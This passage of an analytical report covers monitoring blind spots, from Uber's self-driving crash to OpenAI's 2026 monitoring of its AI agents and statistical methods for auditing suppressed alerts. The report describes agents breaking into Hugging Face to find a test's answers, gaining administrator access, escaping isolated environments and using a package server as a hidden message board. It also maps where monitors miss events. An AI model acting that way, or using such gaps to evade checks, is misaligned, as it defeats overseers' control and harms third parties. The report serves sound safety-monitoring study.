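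At 43 mph, the one-second delay determines whether the car can stop in time only when it has between 1.4 and 2.4 seconds' notice. With more notice, it can stop despite the delay. With less, it can't stop even without the delay, although braking earlier would reduce the force of the impact. In Tempe, the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which was slightly too late to stop at the car's actual speed, even without the delay. At 25 mph, the car could have stopped in that time without the delay but not with it.

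How hard the car would still have hit her depends on which of Uber's limits are removed. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began and travelled nearly 19 metres during it. The estimates below use those distances and ignore the brakes' response time and the chance that she would have walked out of the car's path.

| Response | Speed on reaching the point of impact |
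|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking at 7 m/s² after the delay | about 37 mph |
| No delay, with Uber's original braking limits | about 35 mph |
| No delay, with braking allowed to build up four times as fast | about 23 mph |
| No delay, with immediate braking at 7 m/s² | about 17 mph |
| No delay, with immediate full braking | stops just short |

Removing only the delay would have reduced the impact speed by about 4 mph. Removing the delay and braking faster would have reduced it by about 16 mph and cut the impact energy by nearly two-thirds. The final row uses the 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) that police measured for this car on this road. At that rate the car would have needed about 21 metres to stop, which would have left very little margin.

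### Volvo's disabled braking

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber and Volvo had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. They did not do this to prevent false alarms, but it meant that no other system in the car would brake while Uber's software waited.

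Volvo simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In the runs without a collision, braking delayed the car enough for her to get out of its way, so it did not have to stop completely.

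Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model and year either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

In the simulation, Volvo's system would also have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Uber's system gave no signal when the delay began and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, so the operator had to notice the hazard on her own when her intervention was most needed.

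### The operator as a backup

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down.

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The car left a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was in view about 74 metres ahead. The NTSB estimated that a driver who began full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped in time. This estimate is cautious. It appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds of braking from the time to impact, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. A calculation based on distance gives about 2.7 seconds.

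The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs.

Uber had reason to expect its operators to be inattentive. Research on automation has consistently found that people are poor at watching for rare failures and get worse as a system becomes more reliable. Suppressing needless braking could add to this problem, because operators have less reason to pay attention to a car that rarely does anything alarming. In autumn 2017, Uber also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the videos. Its occasional checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phone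 use, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed videos of the operator in the Tempe crash.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads immediately after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had made changes to several layers of the system:

- The software no longer waited before emergency braking, and it braked even when it could only soften an impact.
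- Braking could build up four times as fast.
- The software kept an object's previous positions after changing its classification, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.
- Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on. Uber had changed its radar frequencies, and engineers from both companies had set rules for which system had priority.
- Each car had two operators again, and a camera set off a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

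Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. In the simulation, the car identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking more than four seconds before it, and avoided the collision. Like Volvo's result, this one comes from the company that made the system.

Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased the number of false alarms, which suggests that the delay may have been unnecessary. But the company was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, and it had improved the software's tracking at the same time. The result does not show how often the new software would brake needlessly at 45 mph on the roads of Tempe.

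### What a mask and a delay each miss

The mask at Guam blocked every alert in the area, no matter how low an aircraft flew or how long it stayed there. An alert ten minutes before impact would have been lost just like the one 64 seconds before impact. More accurate radar or a better terrain map would not have helped while the mask remained. The misses were therefore systematic, and the mask covered the places where aircraft came closest to the ground.

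A delay causes systematic misses only for hazards that leave too little time to respond after it, and better detection can reduce the number of these misses. If Uber's software had identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact, it would have had 3.5 seconds left after the one-second delay. Even under the original braking limits, the car needed only about two seconds to stop at that speed. But how long a delay is safe depends on the car's speed, so a delay that is safe in slow traffic can be too long on a faster road.

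The two kinds of blind spot also require different tests. A test aircraft can find a mask by flying too low in the area the system is supposed to cover. After the Guam crash, the FAA flew such tests at 23 sites and found another masked area, at Florence, South Carolina, according to the NTSB chronology. A test for a delay has to vary how late the hazard appears. A car with a one-second delay could pass every test that gave it four seconds' notice and still hit a person who stepped out two seconds ahead of it.

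## OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during tests. The monitors that might have caught them were not running on those tests, whereas Guam's altitude warning had covered the whole island until the FAA masked it. OpenAI's monitors look for *misalignment*, which here means behaviour that departs from what the developer wants, such as deception or unauthorised action. OpenAI has since extended them to most of its agents' work and, because of false alarms, has restricted the hours when an alert may call someone in.

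### Monitoring coding agents in March 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its staff use. GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its strongest models at the time, read what each agent had seen and done, including its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. OpenAI said that the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that the rest came mainly from unusual or local set-ups.

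The monitor caught agents working around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI found no sabotage and no evidence that agents were pursuing anything beyond their task. It also reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently. This is an easy test of recall, because employees report only what they happen to see. The incident reports at the Illinois supercomputing centre had the same limitation.

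METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, tested the monitoring for three weeks from 21 July. They found that about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). That would be a hundred times the 0.1% OpenAI had reported in March. The test was a pilot, and OpenAI could withhold information it considered confidential. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses the testers found.

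### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

On 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The intrusion lasted until 13 July. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they were looking for the test's answers.

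The table lists the signals that reached OpenAI's staff before they understood what had happened.

| Date | Signal | Response | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | An internal team saw agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet without permission | No recorded intervention | Missing coverage; observation did not reach the leaders of incident response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue | Local decision without escalation |
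| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal server | Staff found a serious compromise and rebuilt the server | Local fix without escalation |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests involving identities and permissions | Staff stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day | Missing coverage in the preceding days; slow containment |

In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplies software packages. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring had concentrated on coding agents and largely did not cover research work of this kind. Nobody silenced an alert, so this was not suppression. People noticed the behaviour, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

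The alert of 27 June was correct. The staff who investigated it found that agents in ExploitGym were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI does not give their reason. A cybersecurity test should look like an attack, so staff could easily have taken the scanning for a benign trigger. If so, they closed a true alert as harmless, which would count as suppression. The evidence shows only that they made a local decision and that the leaders did not learn what it was about.

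The agents set off the 5 July alert indirectly, by using the package server so heavily that it stopped working. While repairing it, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator access. They had a rebuilt server running within about five and a half hours of opening the incident, and they told the software's maker about the weakness the next day. The repair fixed the server but did not change the agents' behaviour. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

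OpenAI's timeline lists no further alert until 19 July, although the whole Hugging Face intrusion took place in between. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

The 19 July alert concerned new activity inside OpenAI's research systems. It arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents gained control of more of the research environment. The alert led staff to discover the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended.

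Anthropic had a similar gap in coverage. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that the company reviewed some internal traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, and that incidents in its cybersecurity tests occurred in that traffic. Random sampling doesn't systematically exclude any type of record, but at this rate it leaves 99.8% of records unreviewed. If an incident leaves 100 separate records, the chance that a reviewer sees at least one is only about 18% (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰).

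### The layered monitor

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it widened its monitoring during a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. It described the resulting system on 29 October 2026 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system covers every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship. It also covers all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most work with models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

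Four automated layers examine the traffic. The first is cheap to run, and the later ones use more computing power on fewer cases.

| Layer | What it examines | What it may discard |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | The agent's internal activations | Unflagged traffic, except a random 5% |
| 1. Reviewing model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Anything it judges acceptable |
| 2. Investigating agents | All available records of the agent's work | Suspicions that the wider context explains |
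| 3. Automated investigation | Network logs, system records and earlier incidents | Cases that do not seem to need a person |

The probes belong to the same family as those that screen users' conversations. OpenAI has tuned them for high recall, at the cost of false alarms. It is still assessing whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag. This rescues few missed events. If the probes flag a share *r* of true events, the share that reaches the reviewing model is

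$$r + 0.05\,(1-r)$$

With *r* at 80%, the result is 81%. The sample is more useful for finding out what the probes miss.

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model, which reviews them each time an agent finishes a turn or condenses its history to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

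When the reviewing model flags something, two kinds of agent investigate. A security investigator looks for events that may need intervention, such as unauthorised access. An alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying, even if it poses no immediate danger. A case the security investigator dismisses can therefore still be kept for research. OpenAI also compares alignment reports across cases for recurring patterns, which could help staff connect events such as those of May and June.

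The investigators can read an agent's earlier history because some problems are hard to see in a short extract. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for long tasks. Limited internal use of the model had exposed failures that earlier evaluations missed. OpenAI paused access to it, then added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

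OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, and audits current internal traffic. It reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two sister models, Terra and Luna. Part of this advantage came from instructions that OpenAI had optimised for Sol. According to Diario TI, the company publishes no numerical detection rates, so outsiders cannot estimate the recall of any layer or of the whole system. More generally, the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

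The missing error rates also make the monitors' findings harder to interpret. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of three ways the company measures whether its models behave as intended. If flags fell from 100 to 60 a month after staff changed both the model and the monitor's instructions, the model might have improved or the monitor might have become less sensitive. Running both versions of the monitor on the same past traffic would help separate the two explanations.

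### False alarms and the hours of paging

A high-priority security alert pages members of the security and training teams, usually within 15 minutes. In August OpenAI wrote that the most severe alerts would page someone at any hour. By late October, Diario TI reports, false alarms had kept OpenAI from using round-the-clock paging for all its work, so only alerts from training the most advanced models could page someone at any time. Alerts from other traffic could page staff only during working hours, and paging was off for internal Codex traffic.

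This is a form of suppression, though it only delays alerts if staff read them later. If working hours run from nine to six on weekdays, they cover 45 of the 168 hours in a week, or 27%. An alert sent just after six on Friday would go unread for about 63 hours, until nine on Monday.

Agents keep working at weekends. The security alert of 27 June arrived on a Saturday, and those of 5 and 19 July arrived on Sundays. These alerts came from other monitoring tools, which had on-call staff, so the October schedule would not have delayed them. But under that schedule, a misalignment monitor observing an evaluation on those days could not have paged anyone.

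Turning off pages for Codex may be more defensible. A coding agent often works for an employee who can see what it is doing, and false alarms about clumsy commands could quickly exhaust the people on call. No figure is available for how many serious Codex alerts arrive when no such employee is watching, but OpenAI could count them in its stored alerts without paging anyone.

### The 30-minute rule

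OpenAI's August report also introduced a rule for staff who do receive a page. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, before this rule existed, the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop.

Suppose staff are paged 100 times a year, 10 of them for real problems. Within half an hour they can confirm 4 of the real problems and rule out 60 of the 90 false alarms, which leaves 36 alerts unresolved.

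| Decision on the 36 unresolved alerts | Real problems that continue | Needless pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unless the danger is confirmed | 6 | 0 |
| Pause unless the alert is shown to be false | 0 | 30 |

The new rule stops six more real problems at a cost of 30 needless pauses, or five for each. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm from letting a real problem continue, *H*, and the cost of a needless pause, *K*. If an unresolved alert has a probability *p* of being real, pausing is better when

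$$pH > (1-p)K, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{H}{K} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Here *p* is 6 in 36, so a pause is justified only if the harm it could prevent is more than five times the loss it causes. If only one unresolved alert in 100 were real, the harm would have to be more than 99 times the loss. A pause wastes computing time and delays research, but staff can usually resume the work. They cannot undo a break-in at another company, so a high ratio of harm to loss seems reasonable for serious alerts.

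The rule depends on what counts as a false positive. On 27 June, staff could attribute the network scanning to a cybersecurity test, but that did not make it harmless. If staff can clear an alert just by showing that a test caused the activity, the same mistake could happen again. A stricter reading would require them to show that the agent stayed within the test's limits.

The rule also makes false alarms more disruptive. A false page used to take up some staff time, but now it can halt a training run. Research teams therefore have more reason to ask for fewer pages, and an operator can reduce them by raising the severity that triggers a page or by exempting more work. The rule gives no protection when a page is suppressed in these ways, because it takes effect only when an alert reaches someone. No published evidence shows that OpenAI restricted paging for this reason, but its restrictions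 do limit when the rule applies.

Even a prompt response leaves time for damage, since 15 minutes for the page and 30 for the decision add up to 45. In July, agents shared working credentials from Hugging Face's production systems with one another only 26 minutes after the first leak of confidential data from those systems. NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts can pause the affected work automatically. In October, OpenAI was still developing a safeguard that would pause work if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes, which would help when the person on call is asleep or overloaded.

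### Replaying the July incident

To test the new system, OpenAI fed it the recorded behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the real breach. According to the Tribune, OpenAI believes responders would have had "time to interrupt the activity" before the agents reached external services.

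The result shows that the records contained enough evidence for an early warning, but it is a poor guide to how often the system would catch a new incident, because the developers knew what had happened in July. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight improved recall for this kind of behaviour in its retrospective reviews of past runs. Any monitor improved after an incident has the same advantage when tested on that incident. OpenAI could avoid this by improving the monitor with all its recorded incidents except one and testing it on the one left out, as Uetz and colleagues did with alert rankings.

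Replaying an attack also doesn't measure false alarms. A monitor that flagged every ExploitGym session would have passed the replay test. OpenAI reports that the safeguards on its commercial products would have marked high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe. But ExploitGym tasks require models to write working exploits, so those safeguards would presumably have flagged many honest attempts too. A fair assessment would run the same monitor, with the same thresholds, on ordinary cybersecurity tests and count the alerts.

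The replay also doesn't cover what happens after an alert. OpenAI's responders had correct alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the problem continued after both. The day of the week could also matter. The breach began on a Saturday by UTC, so a warning more than 30 hours earlier would have come on Thursday or Friday, with some working time left. If the agents had escaped on Friday evening instead, the 30 hours would have ended early on Sunday, and under the October schedule an alert from an evaluation would have paged nobody until Monday.

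Nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the replay. METR and Redwood tested the earlier version of the monitoring, so their findings neither confirm nor contradict the replay's result.

### Detection and containment on 20 September

A real incident was a better test of speed. On 20 September, a model in a training run reached the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The developers could not have tuned the monitors on this event, although they had spent the summer studying agents that escaped in other ways.

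Detection worked well, but the isolation had already failed. The run was still under way when the review began, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The 18 minutes therefore measure only the time until someone started looking. How long the model could reach the internet also depends on how quickly a person or an automatic control can cut the connection.

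For this reason, a developer has to test whether it can stop a run separately from whether it can detect a problem in it. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of escapes in time and the stop command works 80% of the time. If the two are independent, the developer promptly contains 76% of escapes. Raising detection to 99% would increase this only to about 79%, while raising the stop command's reliability to 99% would increase it to about 94%. OpenAI paused its most advanced reinforcement learning for 11 days to strengthen containment, and resumed it on 1 October.

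The date was a Sunday, but under the schedule OpenAI described in October, alerts from this kind of training run can page someone at any hour. If the same behaviour had occurred in an ordinary evaluation, a person might not have seen it until Monday.

### Shared errors among model-based monitors

Layers 1 to 3 all rely on AI models or agents to judge what another agent did. Similar models may make similar mistakes, and then a second opinion adds less than it seems to. If two monitors miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of true events, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

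$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

OpenAI said in March that it used several monitors, including older models, on each coding session. This can reduce the number of missed events if the monitors' errors differ. For example, suppose two monitors each miss 10% of events and either can raise an alert alone. Both miss the same event 1% of the time if their errors are independent, 5.5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 10% if the correlation is 1.

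Shared misses do more damage to the checks on a cascade than to its recall, which they do not lower in this way. Suppose the probes miss 100 true events in a month, so the random 5% sample contains about five of them. If the reviewing model catches most true events but only one in five of the kind the probes miss, it will find about one. OpenAI would then estimate that the probes had missed 20 events instead of 100.

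The evidence on how much errors overlap is mixed. AIDA, the alert-sorting procedure described earlier, caught 23 of the 26 attack alerts that five other approaches using the same model had all missed. Much of the overlap therefore seems to have come from how those five used the model and gathered evidence. This is encouraging for OpenAI's design, since its later layers can use fuller histories and network logs. The reviewing model, however, sees only the context that the agent had. If something there makes an unauthorised action look acceptable, the reviewer may accept it too.

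Activation probes are a promising source of evidence because they read a model's internal activations rather than its text. A model's written reasoning does not always match what it goes on to do, and probes can sometimes predict unsafe behaviour better than a reader of the text can. However, OpenAI does not use the probes on its most advanced training runs or on Codex traffic. This avoids losing cases that the probes would have missed, but it also means that a language model reading text makes the first judgement.

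Choosing a stronger monitor can conflict with choosing a more independent one. OpenAI's best results came from Sol, but a developer's strongest model may share training methods and weaknesses with the agents it monitors. According to Diario TI, Anthropic's internal monitors are weaker models than the ones they monitor. That might make some shared failures less likely, but a weaker model may also fail to recognize what the agent is doing. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes having independent evaluators work inside AI companies to test monitoring systems. It lists the coverage, capability and trustworthiness of monitors as separate claims to test, and a good result on one would not establish the others.

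Some useful signals don't require a language model. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as any other task. Staff could use a simple count of failed attempts to choose where to look more closely. They should still monitor the other tasks, because otherwise they would miss the remaining 7% of the tasks discussed.

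Lowering a model's reward whenever a monitor flags its reasoning can also teach the model to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up, an effect OpenAI says it has observed. The company therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a misalignment monitor flags a training example, and keeps the example in training. This protects the monitor's future recall, but training may reinforce the bad behaviour if it earned a reward.

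Investigators face the same problem of shared errors after an incident. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe how METR's team used AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, for roughly $400,000. The team worried about whether the AI was describing the agents' actions truthfully. People could not read everything instead because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

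## How to measure what suppression misses

People can read only a small part of what a monitor records, usually the part it has flagged. Investigators label the alerts they review as true or false, but nobody labels suppressed alerts. An operator can therefore use its records to count the false alarms its staff handled and the attacks they caught, but not the true alerts that were suppressed. To count those, it has to examine the suppressed alerts as well.

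### Why recall looks too good

Medical researchers have the same problem with screening tests. A biopsy can confirm cancer, but doctors mostly recommend one when a scan looks abnormal. In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed a correction for the resulting error, *verification bias*. Cronin and Vickers illustrate the bias with 500 imaginary patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008). Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scans detected 50 of 55 cases, an apparent recall of 91%.

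The correction scales each group up to its full size. If *A* patients have abnormal scans and *B* have normal ones, and *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the shares of verified patients in each group who have the disease, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{A\,p_A}{A\,p_A + B\,p_B} = \frac{100 \times 50/75}{100 \times 50/75 + 400 \times 5/40} = 57\%$$

The same formula applies to an alert filter, with *A* as the alerts it passes and *B* as those it suppresses. If nobody checks the suppressed alerts, *p*ᵦ is unknown, and the filter's recall calculated from labelled alerts alone will always be 100%, however many true alerts the filter discards.

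Precision doesn't have this problem. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive values stay unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets verified. An operator that investigates every alert it passes on, or a random sample of them, can therefore measure precision correctly while knowing nothing about recall. Even researchers can overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had this bias and their authors had not recognised it.

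The correction also assumes that only the test result influenced which alerts were verified. Suppose analysts reopen 40 suppressed alerts because they looked odd, and 4 turn out to be true. The filter in the running example suppresses 9,500 alerts each day, so applying that 10% rate to all of them would give an estimate of 950 lost true alerts, although only 20 true events occur.

Lakkaraju and colleagues studied a related problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). If a judge denies bail, the court never learns whether the defendant would have failed to appear, and the judge may have relied on information that isn't in the records. Weighting the known cases more heavily may not help. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. One reason is that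 if analysts close every alert of a certain kind, there are no labelled examples of that kind to weight.

Differences between decision-makers can reveal some of what suppression misses. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method called contraction, which compares human decisions with a model's predictions. An operator could make a similar comparison by randomly assigning 10,000 alerts to each of two analysts. If one investigates 1,000 and confirms 60 as true, while the other investigates 300 and confirms 35, the second probably closed about 25 true alerts that the first would have investigated, because both sets should have contained about the same number of true alerts. The comparison requires no extra investigations, but it can't reveal the true alerts that both analysts would close.

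### How a filter confirms its own mistakes

Missing labels do more damage when a filter learns from them. Suppose 2% of one kind of alert are true, and analysts investigate the first 40 and find them all harmless, which would happen by chance about 45% of the time. The filter learns to suppress this kind, and 300 such alerts arrive each month. If the operator counts suppressed alerts as harmless when retraining the filter, the record after a year shows 3,640 harmless alerts and no true ones. The record appears to strongly support the filter's rule, although the filter has suppressed about 72 true alerts. Leaving suppressed alerts out of the training data would stop the false evidence from growing, but the rule would still be based on only the original 40 alerts.

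In *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000), the learner gets *one-sided feedback*, meaning that it finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter whose user never looks in the spam folder.

They also restate the earlier paper's result on what one-sided feedback costs. For an alert filter, a mistake is either a needless investigation or a suppressed true alert. Suppose that a learner that sees every label makes at most *M*₊ needless investigations and suppresses at most *M*₋ true alerts. A learner with one-sided feedback on *T* alerts can then limit its expected mistakes to

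$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

With *M*₊ = 20, *M*₋ = 4 and 10,000 alerts, the limit rises from 24 mistakes to 420. With a million alerts it is 4,020, a much smaller share of the total. The learner stays within this limit by randomly investigating some alerts that it would otherwise discard. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* has since shown that a learner doesn't need randomness, but it still has to check some alerts that look harmless. The formula holds only if one fixed rule classifies every alert correctly, which is unrealistic if attackers change their methods.

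Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated insurers who update a fraud model using the claims they investigate. Each claim had two characteristics between 0 and 1, each with a true weight of 1. An insurer that always investigated the most suspicious claim chose one with both characteristics at 1 every time. Such claims reveal only the sum of the weights, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit them as well as the true weights. After 1,000 investigations, its estimated weights had converged to wrong values. An insurer that chose claims at random, with higher chances for more suspicious ones, recovered the true weights.

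The simulation shows how the error arises, but fraud was common in it. With these weights, even the least suspicious claim has a 50% chance of being fraudulent. At the running example's base rate, random checks would find true events much less often, so learning would be much slower.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct way to measure what suppression misses is an *audit sample*, a random selection of suppressed alerts that someone reads in full. If the operator reads a fraction *a* of the suppressed alerts and finds *m* true ones, the estimated number lost is *m*/*a*. In the running example, the filter suppresses about 9,500 alerts a day, of which 0.9 on average are true. With a 5% audit, the operator reads 475 of them a day and finds a true alert about once every 22 days, and each one found represents an estimated 20 lost.

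Over 30 days, the filter passes about 513 true alerts and suppresses 27, so its recall is 95%. The recall estimated from the audit could easily be different.

| True alerts found in 30 days | Chance | Estimated true alerts lost | Estimated recall of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 35% | 20 | 96% |
| 2 | 24% | 40 | 93% |
| 3 | 11% | 60 | 90% |
| 4 or more | 5% | 80 or more | 87% or less |

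Finding nothing does not mean that the filter loses nothing. If each suppressed alert has a probability *p* of being true, the chance of finding no true alerts among *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this *rule of three* to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a certain complication. If one day's audit of 475 alerts finds nothing, the limit is 3/475 of 9,500 alerts, or about 60 lost true alerts a day. That is three times the number of true events in the whole stream, so the operator learns almost nothing from one day without finds. After 30 such days, the limit falls to about 2 a day.

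*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using these limits as cautious estimates in later calculations can backfire. For example, an operator who planned for 60 lost true alerts a day might abandon a filter that actually loses fewer than one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining limits for separate groups compounds their pessimism, so adding them up gives too high a total. If the suppressed alerts fall into ten kinds and 30 days of auditing find no true alerts, the limit for each kind is about 2 a day, and the limit for all ten together is also about 2 rather than the 20 that adding would give.

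The people who read the sample can make mistakes too. If they mistake one in a thousand harmless alerts for a true one, they will report about one false find every two days, ten times as many as the real ones. A second reader can quickly check the few finds. It is harder to correct for true alerts that the first reader dismisses, because a second reader would have to reread the whole sample. Planting known true alerts in the sample would show how often readers miss them.

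An operator who wants to count attacks instead of alerts also needs to adjust the estimate. One attack can set off over a thousand alerts, as happened at the Illinois supercomputing centre. A 5% sample would almost certainly include some alerts from such an attack, but it has only a 5% chance of including an attack with a single alert. If an attack has *k* suppressed alerts, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, and the operator can count each attack found as 1 divided by this chance. An attack with one suppressed alert then counts as 20 attacks, and one with ten counts as about 2.5.

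The staff in the running example can read only 500 alerts a day, so auditing 475 suppressed alerts would leave them time for only 25 of the alerts the filter passed. They would miss almost 16 more true alerts each day, while the audit would recover one every 22 days. A 5% audit therefore makes sense only with additional staff or for a limited period. It is useful because it can find a kind of alert that the filter suppresses every time, and correcting the filter then recovers all later alerts of that kind.

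Auditing the filter also misses the two true events a day that the monitor never flags. These are among about 990,000 unflagged events, so reading 475 unflagged events a day would turn up a true one about every three years. After thirty days without finding any, reviewers could conclude only that the monitor misses at most about 200 true events a day. OpenAI samples a random 5% of the agent traffic that its probes do not flag, which is feasible because a model reads the sample.

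### Reading more where a loss is likely

An operator can improve the estimate by reading a larger share of the suppressed alerts in some groups than in others. Suppose 500 of the 9,500 alerts suppressed each day scored just below the filter's threshold and the other 9,000 scored far below it. Over 30 days, 24 of the 27 lost true alerts are in the group just below the threshold.

| Group | Suppressed per day | Read per day, even sample | Read per day, uneven sample | Each find counts as (uneven sample) |
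|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 500 | 25 | 250 | 2 |
| Far below | 9,000 | 450 | 225 | 40 |

Both samples contain 475 alerts a day. To correct for the uneven reading, the operator divides the finds in each group, *m*ₕ, by the fraction of that group it read, *a*ₕ:

$$\text{estimated true alerts lost} = \sum_h \frac{m_h}{a_h}$$

In 30 days, the even sample finds about one true alert and the uneven sample finds about twelve. The typical error (standard deviation) of the estimate falls from about 23 alerts with the even sample to about 12 with the uneven one. But if the operator has guessed wrongly and 24 of the 27 true alerts are far below the threshold, the uneven sample's typical error rises to about 31. The uneven sample is also less useful for ruling out large losses far below the threshold. If it finds no true alerts there in 30 days, the upper limit on losses in that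 group is about 4 a day, compared with 2 for the even sample.

The operator can use the same method to read more alerts where a miss would do more harm, such as those about a payroll server. However, every group of alerts must have some chance of being selected. U.S. Bank tested only cases just below its thresholds, so its tests did not meet this condition.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested such weighting on a program that finds paragraphs about wages. The program's developers drew 60 paragraphs from each of ten groups, weighted the results and repeated this 1,000 times. Estimated recall averaged about 95% with both even and uneven sampling, but uneven sampling reduced the spread of the estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

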